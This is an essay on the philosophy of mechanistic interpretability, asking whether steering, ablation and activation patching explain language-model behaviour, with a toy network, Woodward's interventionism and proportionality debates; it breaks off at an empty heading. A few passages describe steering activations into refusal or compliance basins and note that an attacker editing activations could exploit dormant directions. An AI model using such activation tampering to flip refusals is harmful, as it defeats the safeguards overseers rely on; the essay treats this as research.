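# When a Small Activation Edit Explains a Model's Behaviour

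## Activation edits and causal explanation by intervention

An activation edit changes the numbers inside a neural network while the network is running. In a large language model, the kind of neural network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, a small edit can change which city the model names as the capital of a country. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies how such networks turn inputs into outputs, use these edits as evidence about why a model behaves as it does.

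Researchers and philosophers disagree about how much can be concluded from a successful activation edit. It shows at least that a change at a particular place inside the model can change the behaviour. Whether it also explains the behaviour depends on what an explanation is, and much of the debate draws on the philosopher James Woodward's theory of causation, set out in *Making Things Happen* (2003).

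### Activations and three ways to edit them

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, "camembert" might become "cam", "emb" and "ert". The model turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Nearly all recent models are Transformers. In a Transformer layer, components called attention heads move information between token positions, another component transforms each position's vector separately, and the layer adds the results to the existing vectors. The philosophers Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, describe the result as parallel streams, one for each token position, which every layer reads from and writes to. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score for each possible next token.

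The activation h is the vector at a given layer and token position. The model computes new activations for every prompt, but its weights, the numbers learned in training, stay the same. An activation edit does not change the weights.

Networks tend to represent a feature, such as whether a noun is plural, across many of the numbers in h, and each number usually helps represent many features. Researchers therefore often look for a direction, given by a vector v, such that the component of h along v tracks the feature they care about.

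Suppose a toy network's activation has only three numbers, h = (a1, a2, a3). a1 is 1 when the prompt is in Spanish and 0 otherwise, a2 is 0 on every ordinary prompt, and a3 encodes the topic. The network replies in Spanish when 2·a1 + 4·a2 − 1 is positive, and in English otherwise. A Spanish prompt gives a score of 1 and an English prompt a score of −1, so the network answers each in its own language.

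**Steering** adds a fixed vector to the activation:

h′ = h + αv

Here v is the steering vector, and the coefficient α sets how strongly it is applied. With v = (1, 0, 0) and α = 1, an English prompt's score changes from −1 to 1, and the model replies in Spanish. Any α above 0.5 would also produce a Spanish reply. Millière and Buckner describe a real case from Othello-GPT, a small Transformer that researchers trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without the rules or a picture of the board. Neel Nanda and colleagues found that its activations encode each square as empty, as belonging to the player whose turn it is, or as belonging to the opponent. When they shifted the activations for an empty square in the "player" direction, the network's predicted moves changed to fit a board on which that player held the square.

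**Ablation** removes something. The crudest version sets one number, or a whole component, to zero. Another sets it to its average over many prompts. To remove a direction, researchers project it out:

h′ = h − (h·v̂)v̂

where v̂ is the direction scaled to length one and h·v̂ measures how far h extends along it. Projecting out (1, 0, 0) in the toy network sets a1 to 0, and a Spanish prompt then gets an English reply. If a quarter of all prompts were in Spanish, the average of a1 would be 0.25, and putting that average in its place would also give English, with a score of −0.5.

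A feature may lie along several directions. Shauli Ravfogel and colleagues designed iterative nullspace projection to remove such features. They train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the feature from the activations, and project out the direction it relies on. They then train another probe on what is left and repeat the process to remove whatever the probes can still detect. If the model now does worse at its task, they infer that it had been using the feature.

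**Activation patching** copies an activation from one run into another:

h′(B) = h(A)

at a chosen layer and position, where A and B are two prompts. In Millière and Buckner's illustration, the researcher first runs the model on "The capital of France is", gets "Paris", and stores the activations. The same model answers "Berlin" to "The capital of Germany is". The researcher then runs the Germany prompt again, but swaps one component's activation for the stored one from the France run. If the probability of "Paris" rises sharply, that component carried information that the model uses to name the capital. In the toy network, copying a1 from a Spanish run into an English run turns the reply Spanish and leaves its topic alone. Copying all three numbers would bring the other prompt's topic along too.

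### Causes, interventions and explanations

When air pressure drops, a barometer's needle falls and a storm often follows, but pushing the needle down doesn't bring on a storm. Woodward's theory, interventionism, starts from this difference between predicting a storm and causing one. It holds that X causes Y if and only if some possible intervention on X would change Y or the probabilities of Y's different values. X and Y are variables, which can be anything that takes two or more values, such as the position of a needle, the dose of a drug or one number in an activation.

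An intervention on X is a change to X that affects Y, if it affects Y at all, only through X. A doctor who hands out an inert drug may see patients recover because the experience of treatment helps them. Handing out the drug did change whether they took it, but it reached their recovery by another route, so it fails the definition. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, Woodward gives four conditions that a process I must meet to be an intervention on X with respect to Y:

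1. I alone fixes the value of X, so that the usual causes of X no longer have any say.
2. I does not affect Y by a route that bypasses X.
3. Nothing that causes I affects Y by a route that bypasses X.
4. I leaves every other cause of Y as it was, apart from those on the path that runs from I through X to Y.

The effect of X on Y is the value Y takes when an intervention sets X to x, minus the value it takes when an intervention sets X to x′, with the background B the same in both cases. This effect can depend heavily on the background. In the toy network, moving a1 from 0 to 1 switches the reply from English to Spanish as long as a2 is 0. If a2 were 1, the reply would be in Spanish either way, so a1 would have no effect on the language.

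An activation edit meets the four conditions almost by construction if X is the activation itself. The researcher's code changes only the numbers at one layer and position, so any effect on the output comes through those numbers. (Steering adds to the activation the prompt produced rather than replacing it, but in any single run the result is one specific vector, which the researcher could have written in directly.) The conditions are harder to meet when X is something like "the model's representation of the user's language", because the added vector may also alter other things that affect the reply. If it does, the experiment has the same flaw as the doctor's.

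Causes are the raw material of explanations. Blanchard, Vasilyeva and Lombrozo (2018), in *Stability, Breadth and Guidance*, set out what an interventionist asks for at a minimum. Suppose someone wants to know why a car accelerated. An adequate explanation must meet two conditions:

- The cause variable really had the value in question. The driver did press the pedal.
- The outcome truly depended on that variable. Had an intervention kept the pedal up, the car would not have accelerated.

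Blanchard and colleagues require only that the dependence hold in some circumstances, including the actual ones. Pressing the pedal can therefore explain why a car accelerated if the pedal was connected in that car, even though pressing a disconnected pedal does nothing.

This standard is easy to meet. Franklin-Hall (2014), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, points out that any event has an enormous number of minimally adequate explanations. Suppose an angry driver crashes on a wet road, and would not have crashed if the road had been dry or if the driver had been calm. Then the wet road and the anger each explain the crash. So does the car's exact speed of 50 miles an hour, and so does the vaguer fact that it was going faster than 30. Interventionists therefore need further standards to distinguish good explanations from merely passable ones. Woodward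 (2009), in *Causation in Biology*, discusses three: stability (whether the causal relation survives a change of background conditions), proportionality (whether the description of the cause has the right amount of detail) and specificity (roughly, how finely the cause controls its effect and how far it affects that effect alone).

The minimal conditions and the further standards both rest on the idea that explaining an outcome means being able to answer what Woodward calls "what-if-things-had-been-different" questions. These questions also help rule out irrelevant factors. For example, birth control pills do not explain why a man who takes them does not become pregnant, because he would not become pregnant without them either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* adds that causal generalisations differ in how many such questions they can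 be used to answer. Hooke's law, for instance, can be used to calculate the force of a spring at many different extensions, until the spring breaks.

An experimenter who steers the toy network with one value of α learns the answer to one such question. Trying many values would show that the language switches just above 0.5, and the full formula for the score covers every combination of a1 and a2. By this measure, an interventionist would consider steering papers that report a single coefficient only minimally explanatory.

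### Explaining a contrast

"Why did the model reply in Spanish?" could mean several things. The standard example in philosophy is the bank robber Willie Sutton, who told a priest that he robbed banks because that was where the money was. The priest wanted to know why Sutton robbed banks rather than living honestly, but Sutton explained why he robbed banks rather than other places. Gijsbers (2018), in *Reconciling Contrastive and Non-contrastive Explanation*, counts Woodward among the contrastivists, who hold that every explanandum (the thing to be explained) has the form "this rather than that", even when the speaker leaves out the second half.

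People who ask why something happened usually don't say what they are contrasting it with, so listeners have to guess. Besch and Gerstenberg studied how listeners do this in *Why Someone Asked 'Why'*, using 200 participants and 15 short scenarios. In one, Sally opens a window and somebody asks why. The question could mean why Sally opened it rather than Frank, why she opened it at all, or why she didn't turn on the air conditioning instead. One group said which contrast the questioner had in mind, and other groups rated the alternatives in various ways. Ratings of what could have happened instead, given what did happen, best predicted the chosen contrast (a correlation of .82). Ratings of what people had expected beforehand predicted it much less well (.58).

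Opponents of contrastivism hold that we must explain why Adam ate the apple before we can explain why he ate it rather than the banana. Peter Lipton replied that the contrast is sometimes easier to explain than the fact alone. His taste for contemporary plays, for example, may explain why he saw *Jumpers* rather than *Candide* without explaining why he went out at all. Gijsbers thinks the two views can be reconciled, because contrastive explanations are parts of a complete explanation that nobody ever gives in full.

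For activation edits, it is probably enough to explain why a model produced one output rather than another, since the experimenter already compares the output with the edit to the output without it. An edit that turns an English reply into a Spanish one may help to explain why the model uses Spanish rather than English. It does not explain why the model answered rather than refused, so it would be a mistake to report it as an explanation of "the reply".

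### From philosophy of science to neural networks

Interpretability researchers turned to interventions partly because they were disappointed with probes. A probe can show that an activation contains information about, say, grammatical number, but not that the model uses that information. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, compare this to throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. Someone with good enough instruments might work out the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word.

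In the later chapter on interventionist methods, Millière and Buckner trace the remedy to Woodward. Biologists already intervene in this way when they knock out genes to see what goes wrong or use light to switch on modified neurons. Neural networks allow far better control because experimenters can access every number in them. The chapter adopts the philosopher Jacqueline Harding's three conditions for an activation pattern to represent a feature. The pattern must carry information about the feature, influence behaviour in a way that fits the task, and be able to misrepresent the feature. Probes test only the first condition. Testing the second requires interventions, and Millière and Buckner add that the resulting change in behaviour should fit the hypothesis about what the pattern represents and should not be one that merely disturbing the network could produce.

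Belinda Li and colleagues studied models that read stories about draining beakers of coloured liquid. They took the activations from a story in which the first beaker ends up empty and replaced those for the second beaker with activations from a story in which the second beaker ends up empty. No actual text had produced this combination. After the edit, the model's continuations were consistent with both beakers being empty more often than after either story alone, though not always. The same edit had no such effect on a network with random weights, which suggests that the edit itself did not supply the answer.

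Millière and Buckner draw the link to Woodward most explicitly in their account of nullspace projection. In a follow-up study, Ravfogel and colleagues asked whether BERT, an early language model, uses the boundaries of relative clauses to make verbs agree with their subjects. They flipped the information about these boundaries instead of just deleting it, so that the activation coded a word as inside a relative clause when it was outside, or the reverse. They changed as little else as possible, then measured the errors in agreement. Millière and Buckner read this as a direct counterpart of an interventionist counterfactual, in which we alter one factor minimally, hold the rest fixed, and see whether the outcome changes. They are optimistic about such methods but warn of "interpretability illusions" that arise from spurious features or causal dependencies. *Causality is Key for Interpretability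 Claims to Generalise* (2026) still cites Woodward's book on its first page.

### Two questions about one edit

A successful edit raises two questions that are often confused: why the edited run produced the output it did, and why the unedited model behaves as it does.

They differ in the toy network. A researcher gives the network an English prompt, adds 1 to a2, and gets a reply in Spanish, with a score of 3. This run produced Spanish rather than English because a2 was 1, and with a2 at 0 the reply would have been in English. Both minimal conditions hold, and the explanation is hard to dispute because the researcher made the change and observed the result.

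When a user writes to the network in Spanish, it replies in Spanish. The earlier explanation does not apply to this reply, because a2 is 0, as it is on every ordinary prompt, so the explanation's first condition is false. The reply is in Spanish because a1 is 1. If a1 had been 0, the reply would have been in English. An experimenter who saw only prompts and replies could not tell an edit to a1 from an edit to a2, because adding 1 to either turns an English reply into a Spanish one. But only a1 is a mediator, an internal variable through which a change of prompt produces a change of reply.

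Most of the dispute over activation edits concerns the unedited model. Woodward's minimal conditions do not settle it, because an explanation can meet them without showing why the network treats English and Spanish prompts differently. For example, one could say that the network answered an English prompt in English rather than Spanish because a2 was 0, and that it would have answered in Spanish had a2 been 1. Both claims are true, so the explanation is minimally adequate on Woodward's account. But a2 is also 0 for Spanish prompts, so it does not explain the difference.

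## The view that a small successful edit already explains

Under Woodward's minimal conditions, even a2 counts as explaining an English reply. One response is to require more than these conditions for an explanation. Another is to keep them, at least for small edits. On the second view, a researcher who changes a behaviour with a small edit has found something the behaviour depends on, and has to that extent explained it.

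There is a good case for this second response. Stoehr, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models*, treat it as an axiom that a component influences a task only if intervening on it changes how the model does the task. A successful edit passes that test. (They hold only half of the view, because they add that edits elsewhere in the model may work just as well.)

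The size of the edit matters because a large one can succeed trivially. Suppose a researcher runs a model on "The capital of Germany is" and overwrites the final vector, from which the model computes its output scores, with the one from "The capital of France is". The model will answer "Paris" regardless of its earlier computation, so we learn nothing about that computation from the result. A small edit cannot supply the output in this way. A steering vector for Chinese is a list of a few thousand numbers, the same for every prompt, and it cannot contain Chinese grammar or the answer to a user's question. If the model writes a fluent and relevant answer in Chinese when the vector is added, the rest of the network must have done most of the computation, and the edit must have changed something that the rest of the network responds to.

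There is also some evidence that models resist arbitrary small changes. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, found that the activations of several open models lie in "basins", regions where later layers draw nearby activations together. They argue that this corrects many disturbances, and that steering works by moving an activation from one basin to another. They found basins for English, Chinese and Greek, of which the English one was by far the largest. They also found basins for refusing and complying, and pushing a single token's activation into the refusal basin made a model refuse a harmless request. When they set the steering strength case by case, so that each activation landed in the Chinese basin, the model produced 19% fewer non-Chinese tokens and 4% more Chinese ones than with a fixed strength. If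 they are right, a successful edit uses a distinction the model already makes.

### Four meanings of "small"

This argument relies on the edit being small, but an edit can be small by one measure and large by another. Researchers use at least four measures: the length of the added vector, the edit's rank, the number of places it changes, and the length of its description.

An edit's length is the most obvious measure of its size, but not the only one. An edit can change an activation's direction, its length, or both. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) compares probes on seven models and four sets of concepts. Probes given only an activation's direction did nearly as well as probes given the whole activation, while probes given only its length did little better than chance. Two edits of equal length can therefore have very different effects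 on a concept, depending on how far they turn the activation.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, replace plain length with a weighted measure:

(x − h)ᵀ Σ (x − h)

Here h is the original activation, x is the edited one, and Σ is the average of hhᵀ over ordinary text. If Σ were the identity matrix, this would be the squared length of the edit. Weighting by Σ penalises movement more heavily along directions where ordinary activations tend to be large. This is a sensible way to limit side effects. In one model, this measure of damage had a strong negative correlation with accuracy on six benchmarks (r below −0.9). But the weighting also means that the "smallest" edit favours directions where ordinary activations tend to be small.

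The length of one part of a vector is also a poor measure of how much that part matters. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) examines the directions in which changes to a steering vector affect a model's behaviour most sharply. These directions made up only 1–5% of the vector's squared length, but steering along them reversed the intended behaviour in every condition tested, at rates of 53–100%.

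The rank of an edit is the number of independent directions in which it can move the activation. Adding one vector or projecting out one direction has rank one. Iterative nullspace projection, which removes one direction after another, can have a much higher rank. A low-rank edit can still have a large norm, because a single direction with a large enough coefficient will outweigh the rest of the activation.

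Stoehr and colleagues look for edits that are effective (they switch the model between a right and a wrong answer), faithful (they leave the probabilities of other tokens alone) and minimal (they change the activations at few layers and token positions). Their method multiplies the activation at each layer and token position by one learned number, with a penalty that favours leaving most activations unchanged. For a 19-token prompt in the 48-layer model GPT2-XL, this requires 912 numbers. Learning a separate steering vector for each activation would require 1,459,200. On two simple tasks, the multipliers were about as effective and faithful as the vectors. *Task-driven Layerwise Additive Activation Intervention* (2025) uses similar penalties to confine added vectors to a few attention heads. However, an edit with few parameters can still change an activation by a large amount. Halving an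 activation, for example, moves it by half its own length.

Steering fewer tokens can also require a longer vector. Researchers usually steer every token a model generates, but Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) steered a random selection in *A Coin Flip Per Token*. With the coefficient unchanged, steering each token in Llama-3.1-8B with a probability of one half kept over 95% of the reduction in toxic text. But the best coefficient tended to rise as the share of steered tokens fell, so the edit that steers the fewest tokens is unlikely to have the shortest vector.

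Finally, an edit can be small because it can be described briefly. "The average activation on refused requests minus the average on answered ones" takes one line, though the vector it describes may have thousands of non-zero entries.

An edit that is small in any of these four senses is less likely to have replaced the whole computation. But all four describe only the edit, not what the network does without it.

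### Reverse engineering by minimal intervention

Gurushankar and Grover (2021), in *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit*, ask for much more than one successful edit. They had brains in mind, and drew on Yuri Lazebnik's essay *Can a biologist fix a radio?* and on a study by Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording, who applied the methods of neuroscience to an old microprocessor and learned disappointingly little about how it worked. They also cite Woodward in support of explanations that cover how a system behaves after interventions.

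They model a circuit as a set of connected nodes. Each node stores a value and updates it at every time step, using its own value, those of the nodes that feed into it, and sometimes the input. One intervention changes the function that one node computes at one time step. To have reverse engineered the circuit, someone who knows its full wiring must be able to write a program that does the following:

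- It takes any target from an agreed list of desired behaviours.
- It returns the smallest set of interventions that produces the target, or reports that no set of at most L interventions will do so.
- It fits within M bits.

The program may also test up to Q sets of interventions on the circuit. The program's size is limited, so it cannot store a table of every possible intervention and its result. It must find the smallest set of interventions, so it cannot replace the whole circuit with one that already behaves as desired.

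One of their examples is a square grid of N × N nodes in which a message travels along the diagonal from one corner to the other. Each target is to make the message come out at a different node, in row i and column j. The program finds a straight path from that node to the diagonal and returns the |i − j| nodes that need changing. It needs only on the order of log N bits of memory, because the only fact it uses about the grid is that the message follows the diagonal.

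A researcher with one successful activation edit has much less than this. The edit produces one target, and usually nobody has shown that it is the smallest edit that works. The researcher probably found it by averaging activations or by trial and error, rather than deriving it from a compact account of the network. By Gurushankar and Grover's count, steering at every token also requires a separate intervention for each token.

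In the three-number network, the formula 2·a1 + 4·a2 − 1 is the kind of compact account they want. It shows that replacing a1 with 1 − a1 would make the network answer every prompt in the other language. Someone who knows only that adding 1 to a2 gives Spanish couldn't work that out. But their definition does not require an edit to follow the route the network normally uses. If the target is for every reply to be in Spanish, setting a2 to 1 takes one intervention, and no successful edit can take fewer.

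Gurushankar and Grover also prove that their problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can take an arbitrary circuit and always produce the required program. If such an algorithm existed, we could use it to find the interventions that produce some target behaviour in any circuit. It would output no interventions exactly when the circuit already had the behaviour. The algorithm could therefore determine whether any computer program behaves in a given way, which Rice's theorem (1953) shows is impossible for all but trivial kinds of behaviour.

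The proof holds for programs of any length, but it assumes that the program cannot try out interventions and that nodes can hold infinitely many values. With finitely many values, the problem is decidable. Computers store each activation in a fixed number of bits, so the theorem doesn't rule out an algorithm for language models, though one might be too slow to be useful. The theorem also doesn't rule out success with particular circuits, as the grid shows.

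Gurushankar and Grover themselves doubt that minimality has much practical value for artificial networks. A surgeon wants to place as few electrodes in a brain as possible, because each may require an operation. The researchers see no natural reason to limit interventions in an artificial network this way, although they think that finding a minimal set demonstrates a strong understanding of a system.

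### Steering moral judgements in 14 models

Some recent experiments on language models give the view more support than a single edit could. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) investigated whether models have organised moral concepts or merely imitate moral language. They used moral foundations theory, which divides people's moral concerns into Care, Fairness, Loyalty, Authority and Sanctity. They tested seven models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, each in a base version and a version trained to follow instructions.

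For each foundation, they collected about 200 one-sentence scenarios, such as a teenager laughing at someone who has fumbled their groceries. At each layer, they subtracted the average activation on comparison scenarios from the average on these scenarios to get a steering vector. They then gave the models a standard moral questionnaire, adding the vector at the last token of the prompt, and calculated each model's expected rating on a five-point scale from its output probabilities.

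Yu and colleagues applied seven doses, from −20% to +20% of the layer's typical activation length. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation, the score rose roughly linearly with the dose (R² of at least 0.90). The models also kept their general abilities. None of the 11 tested on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, lost more than 2.25 percentage points at these doses, though one model lost 5.2 points at −40%.

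Testing several doses answers several what-if questions rather than one, and the fitted line predicts the results for doses in between.

The 68 out of 70 is less impressive than it sounds, though, because Yu and colleagues tried every layer and, from those that passed the test for a linear response, chose the one with the steepest slope. The figure therefore counts the combinations in which at least one layer responded linearly. Almost any smooth response also looks linear over a short enough range. The effects could be modest too. For the instruction-trained Llama-3.1-8B, they report a slope of 1.42, so the largest dose would move a score by about 0.28 points.

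They also tried a sparser edit. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions, or features, from a large dictionary. In four models, they took the ten features closest in direction to each moral vector, added them together and scaled the sum to length one. This sum changed the ratings more than the original vector did in 17 of 20 combinations. It also did more damage to one model, whose MMLU score fell by up to 3.45 points.

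At the same dose, the ten-feature edit has the same length as the original, and both have rank one and act at a single layer and token. The ten-feature edit is smaller only in description, because someone with the dictionary can specify it by listing ten entries. Some of those entries are informative. In one model, for example, the Care features separate physical suffering from emotional distress. Without the dictionary, which has tens of thousands of entries or more, the edit's description is no shorter than the original's.

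Yu and colleagues then steered the models along the difference between Care and Authority and gave them a different questionnaire about human values. The answers moved in the direction that moral psychology predicts in 76% of 84 cases. Political self-descriptions did so in only 4 of 14 models. Yu and colleagues conclude that models have structured moral representations rather than merely mimicking moral language. This claim is about unedited models, so the steering results support it only if a successful edit reveals something about how a model normally works.

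### The smallest edit to the three-number network

The three-number network shows how this inference can fail. On an English prompt, its activation is (0, 0, a3) and its score is −1, so an edit must raise the score by more than 1 to get a Spanish reply. An edit to a1 alone must change it by more than 0.5, but an edit to a2 alone only has to change it by a little over 0.25, because a2 has twice the weight in the score.

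The shortest successful edit changes both the first and second coordinates. The score rises fastest in the direction (2, 4, 0), so the edit should point that way. It works as soon as it is slightly longer than (0.1, 0.2, 0), which raises the score by 2·0.1 + 4·0.2 = 1 and has length √(0.1² + 0.2²), or about 0.224.

| Edit to an English prompt | Length | Numbers changed | Share of squared length in a2 | New score |
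|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add 0.51 to a1 | 0.51 | 1 | 0% | 0.02 |
| Add 0.26 to a2 | 0.26 | 1 | 100% | 0.04 |
| Add (0.101, 0.202, 0) | 0.226 | 2 | 80% | 0.01 |

In the shortest edit, a2 accounts for 80% of the squared length and 80% of the change in the score. But a2 is a dormant direction, meaning that it never varies on ordinary prompts, although the reply would change if it did.

A careful researcher would also check what happens when the direction is removed. Scaled to length one, it is v̂ = (1, 2, 0)/√5. A Spanish prompt's activation is (1, 0, a3), and its component along v̂ is 1/√5. Projecting the direction out means subtracting (0.2, 0.4, 0), which leaves

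(0.8, −0.4, a3)

The score is now 2·0.8 − 4·0.4 − 1 = −1, and the network replies in English. Adding the direction turns Spanish on and removing it turns Spanish off. The direction would also pass a probing test, because every Spanish prompt has a component of about 0.447 along it and every English prompt has a component of 0.

When nobody edits the network, a1 alone makes it reply in Spanish, so the researcher would be mostly wrong to claim that this direction is how the network represents Spanish. Removing the direction changed the language of the reply only because it pushed a2 to −0.4, a value a2 never takes on an ordinary prompt. If a1 had fallen to 0.8 and a2 had stayed at 0, the score would have been 0.6 and the reply would still have been in Spanish.

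Other definitions of "small" do not fix this. If we count how many numbers an edit changes, a1 and a2 tie, and breaking the tie by length favours a2. Nguyen and colleagues' weighting would be worse, because a2 is always 0 on ordinary prompts and the weighting would therefore count any change to a2 as having size 0. Stoehr and colleagues' multipliers keep a2 at 0, since any multiple of 0 is 0. But a1 is also 0 on an English prompt, so the multipliers cannot produce a Spanish reply.

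How the researcher found the edit matters more. An algorithm that searches for the shortest vector that changes the output will find one that points mostly along a2. The difference between the average activations on Spanish and English prompts has no a2 component, because a2 never varies. Patching between ordinary runs leaves a2 unchanged for the same reason. Yu and colleagues built their moral vectors from similar differences between activations, so the vectors cannot point along a direction that stays constant across all their scenarios.

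They built the vectors from one set of texts and tested them on another, the questionnaire. The results show that moving a model's activations along a vector would change its ratings. Their conclusion also requires that differences along that vector make an unedited model rate one item higher than another, which the results do not show.

### Explaining controllability

People who hold the view can accept all of this and say they were explaining why the network can be pushed into Spanish so easily, not why it normally replies in Spanish to Spanish prompts. If so, they are right to cite a2. Adding 0.224 to a3 would not change the language, but an edit barely longer than that along (1, 2, 0) does, mainly because a2 has a weight of 4 in the score. This is a causal fact about the network that nobody could discover just by recording activations on ordinary prompts.

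This is enough for many purposes. Eshraghi and colleagues want models to write less toxic text, and they can succeed without knowing why models write it. Anyone worried about tampering should also care about a2, because an attacker who can edit activations has no reason to keep to the directions the model normally uses. But the reply doesn't help with questions about how a model works without edits, such as Yu and colleagues' question of whether a model has moral concepts or only mimics them.

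In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a wide-ranging survey, Barez, Wu and colleagues (November 2026) make much the same distinction. They treat successful steering as evidence that a representation causally influences a behaviour, but not as a mechanistic explanation by itself. An added vector may affect several features at once, interact with the model's computations in nonlinear ways, or produce the behaviour through an unintended pathway. A direction that works for one task or model may also fail for another. Barez and colleagues are similarly cautious about experiments that locate a behaviour in a particular component. Transformers often process the same information in several places, so even a component with a strong effect may be only a small part of the mechanism.

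## Proportionality: is the cause described at the right level of detail?

Many interventionists think explanations come in degrees, so a successful edit can have some explanatory value without being a good explanation. Two researchers can run the same edit and both describe it truthfully, yet one may explain the behaviour better by describing the cause at a better level of detail. Proportionality is the standard for judging that level of detail.

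### Yablo's pigeon

The philosopher Stephen Yablo introduced proportionality in 1992 with the example of a pigeon that pecks only at red things. The pigeon is shown a scarlet chip, and it pecks. We could say it pecked because the chip was scarlet, or because the chip was red. Both are true in the sense that the pigeon wouldn't have pecked at a blue chip. But "red" seems the better explanation, because the exact shade made no difference.

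In the journal version of *Causation in Biology* (2010), Woodward turned this into a principle about variables. Ideally, a causal claim should do two things:

- (a) It gives accurate information about the conditions under which the effect would have been different.
- (b) It gives only such information, so that every change in the cause variable brings a change in the effect.

"Scarlet rather than not scarlet" fails (a), because it implies that the pigeon would have ignored a crimson chip. A variable with a separate value for every shade can pass (a) if it comes with a rule about which shades lead to pecking, but it fails (b), because many changes of shade make no difference to whether the pigeon pecks. "Red rather than not red" passes both.

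Philosophers disagree about how much it matters if a cause is not proportional to its effect. McDonald, in *The Proportionality of Common Sense Causal Claims*, defends the strict view that only proportional variables represent genuine causes. Woodward holds that a disproportionate cause is still a cause, but that citing it gives a worse explanation. Woodward's milder view suits activation edits better. It would be odd to deny that adding a vector caused a refusal merely because a shorter vector would also have caused it.

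Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober found a fault in (b). Suppose Y depends on X, X = 3 and X = 22 both give Y = 6, and X is in fact 3. By (b), "Y was 6 because X was 3" is a worse explanation than "Y was 6 because X was 3 or 22". That seems wrong, since a cause isn't defective just because two of its values produce the same effect. Woodward agreed and dropped (b). Under the revised principle, the better explanation is the one that more fully represents how the outcome depends on its causes (Blanchard 2020, *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem*). In a later book, *Causation with a Human Face*, Woodward describes two faults to avoid, falsity (claiming a dependence that does not exist) and omission (leaving out one that does).

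The revised principle allows more detail. In *Proportionality and Causal Dependence*, Hitchcock imagines hanging a 32-pound picture on a hook that can hold 20 pounds. We can say that the picture fell because it weighed more than 20 pounds, or that it weighed 32 pounds and this hook drops anything over 20. The longer version separates what happened from how the effect depends on it, and leaves nothing out. Hitchcock prefers it because the weight in pounds also helps us work out the cost of shipping the picture and whether we can lift it, while "more than 20 pounds" is useful only for this hook.

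In a reply to Hitchcock, Woodward grants that the two versions capture the dependence equally well. He adds that we can still use proportionality to judge how much detail is enough. The pressure of a dilute gas depends almost entirely on its temperature and volume, so we can explain the pressure without knowing where each molecule is.

### Franklin-Hall's variables problem

Franklin-Hall argues that proportionality cannot pick out the kind of explanation scientists give, because interventionists let anything with two or more values count as a variable.

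Suppose a variable has just two values, scarlet and cyan. The pigeon pecks at scarlet and not at cyan, so every change in the variable changes the outcome, and the variable meets the 2010 principle just as well as "red or not red" does. We can construct such a variable for any event by pairing the exact circumstances that preceded it with other exact circumstances that would have led to a different outcome. The principle therefore gives no reason to prefer a general description over a detailed one, or the reverse.

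One repair is to require that the variable's values cover every circumstance that could lead to pecking or to its absence. Scarlet-or-cyan now loses to red-or-not-red, because it doesn't cover crimson or green. But suppose the pigeon would also have pecked if somebody had fed it, tickled its chin or electrically stimulated its cerebellum. Then "the pigeon was shown red, fed, tickled or had its cerebellum stimulated" covers more than "the pigeon was shown red", so by this standard it is a better explanation. Yet it explains very little about why the pigeon pecked. Franklin-Hall calls this "explanatory hypoxia". By the same reasoning, an ecologist could no longer explain a shortage of rabbits by a boom in foxes. The best explanation would be that there were more foxes, or a flood, or hunters, or rabbit influenza, and so on.

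Franklin-Hall then asks whether stability could favour "red" over the long list. The list depends on more background conditions, since a red chip works only in the light, while food may need moving air to carry its smell. But we can write these conditions into the variable: "red in good light, or food in moving air, or ...". The explanation then covers every case and is perfectly stable, because no background conditions are left to fail, but it is even less informative about what happened.

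She concludes that interventionists must limit which variables may appear in an explanation, but she is wary of the two limits she discusses. One would allow only "natural" properties, in the philosopher David Lewis's sense, but we might have no way to identify them except by copying from existing science. The other, from John Campbell, favours variables that we can currently manipulate, which would make the quality of an explanation depend on the tools available at the time. Campbell's limit would also rule out few variables in language models, because an experimenter can set the numbers in an activation to almost anything.

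### Blanchard's reply

Blanchard thinks interventionists can solve the problem without either limit. On their account, an explanation should identify interventions that would have changed the outcome. An explanation is therefore better if it covers more circumstances without losing any of that information.

We lose nothing by moving from "scarlet rather than cyan" to "red rather than not red". Any change from scarlet to cyan is also a change from red to not red, so the second explanation contains everything in the first and more. But we do lose information by moving from "red" to the long list. We learn from "red" that changing the chip's colour alone would have prevented the peck. We can't learn this from the list, because it leaves open the possibility that somebody was also tickling the pigeon.

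This depends on a distinction between alternatives and independent circumstances. Scarlet, crimson and cyan are alternatives, because a chip can be only one of them. Seeing red and being tickled are independent, because either can happen with or without the other. Blanchard gives an explanation credit for covering more alternatives, but not for covering more independent circumstances.

This removes the reason for preferring the list, but it does not yet make "red" the better explanation. So he adds the principle that an explanation is worse if it suggests interventions that would not have worked. (He calls this Specificity, but Woodward uses that word for something else.) The list suggests that keeping people from tickling the pigeon might have prevented the peck, when nobody was tickling it. In another of his examples, Suzy throws a rock at a window at 3.8 metres per second, and any speed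 above 3 would have broken it. "She threw it faster than 3 metres per second" is a better explanation than one that contrasts 3.8 with 2, and also better than "she threw it faster than 3 metres per second, or a bomb went off".

McDonald excludes scarlet-or-cyan in a different way. She requires a variable's values to cover every possibility in the given situation. The variable is acceptable if the chips come from a factory that makes only scarlet and cyan ones, but not if they could be any colour. She also requires the values to exclude one another, so two things that can happen together, such as drinking hemlock and eating it, belong in separate variables.

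Franklin-Hall's objection succeeds against the 2010 wording, which doesn't exclude scarlet-or-cyan. Blanchard's reply deals with the long list, at least for single events, though he thinks a list is a good answer to the question of why pigeons peck in general. But his principles only compare explanations already proposed, and they give no method for finding good variables. This matters more for a network whose activations contain thousands of unlabelled numbers than for pigeons, where it hardly matters because we already have the word "red".

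### A steering threshold

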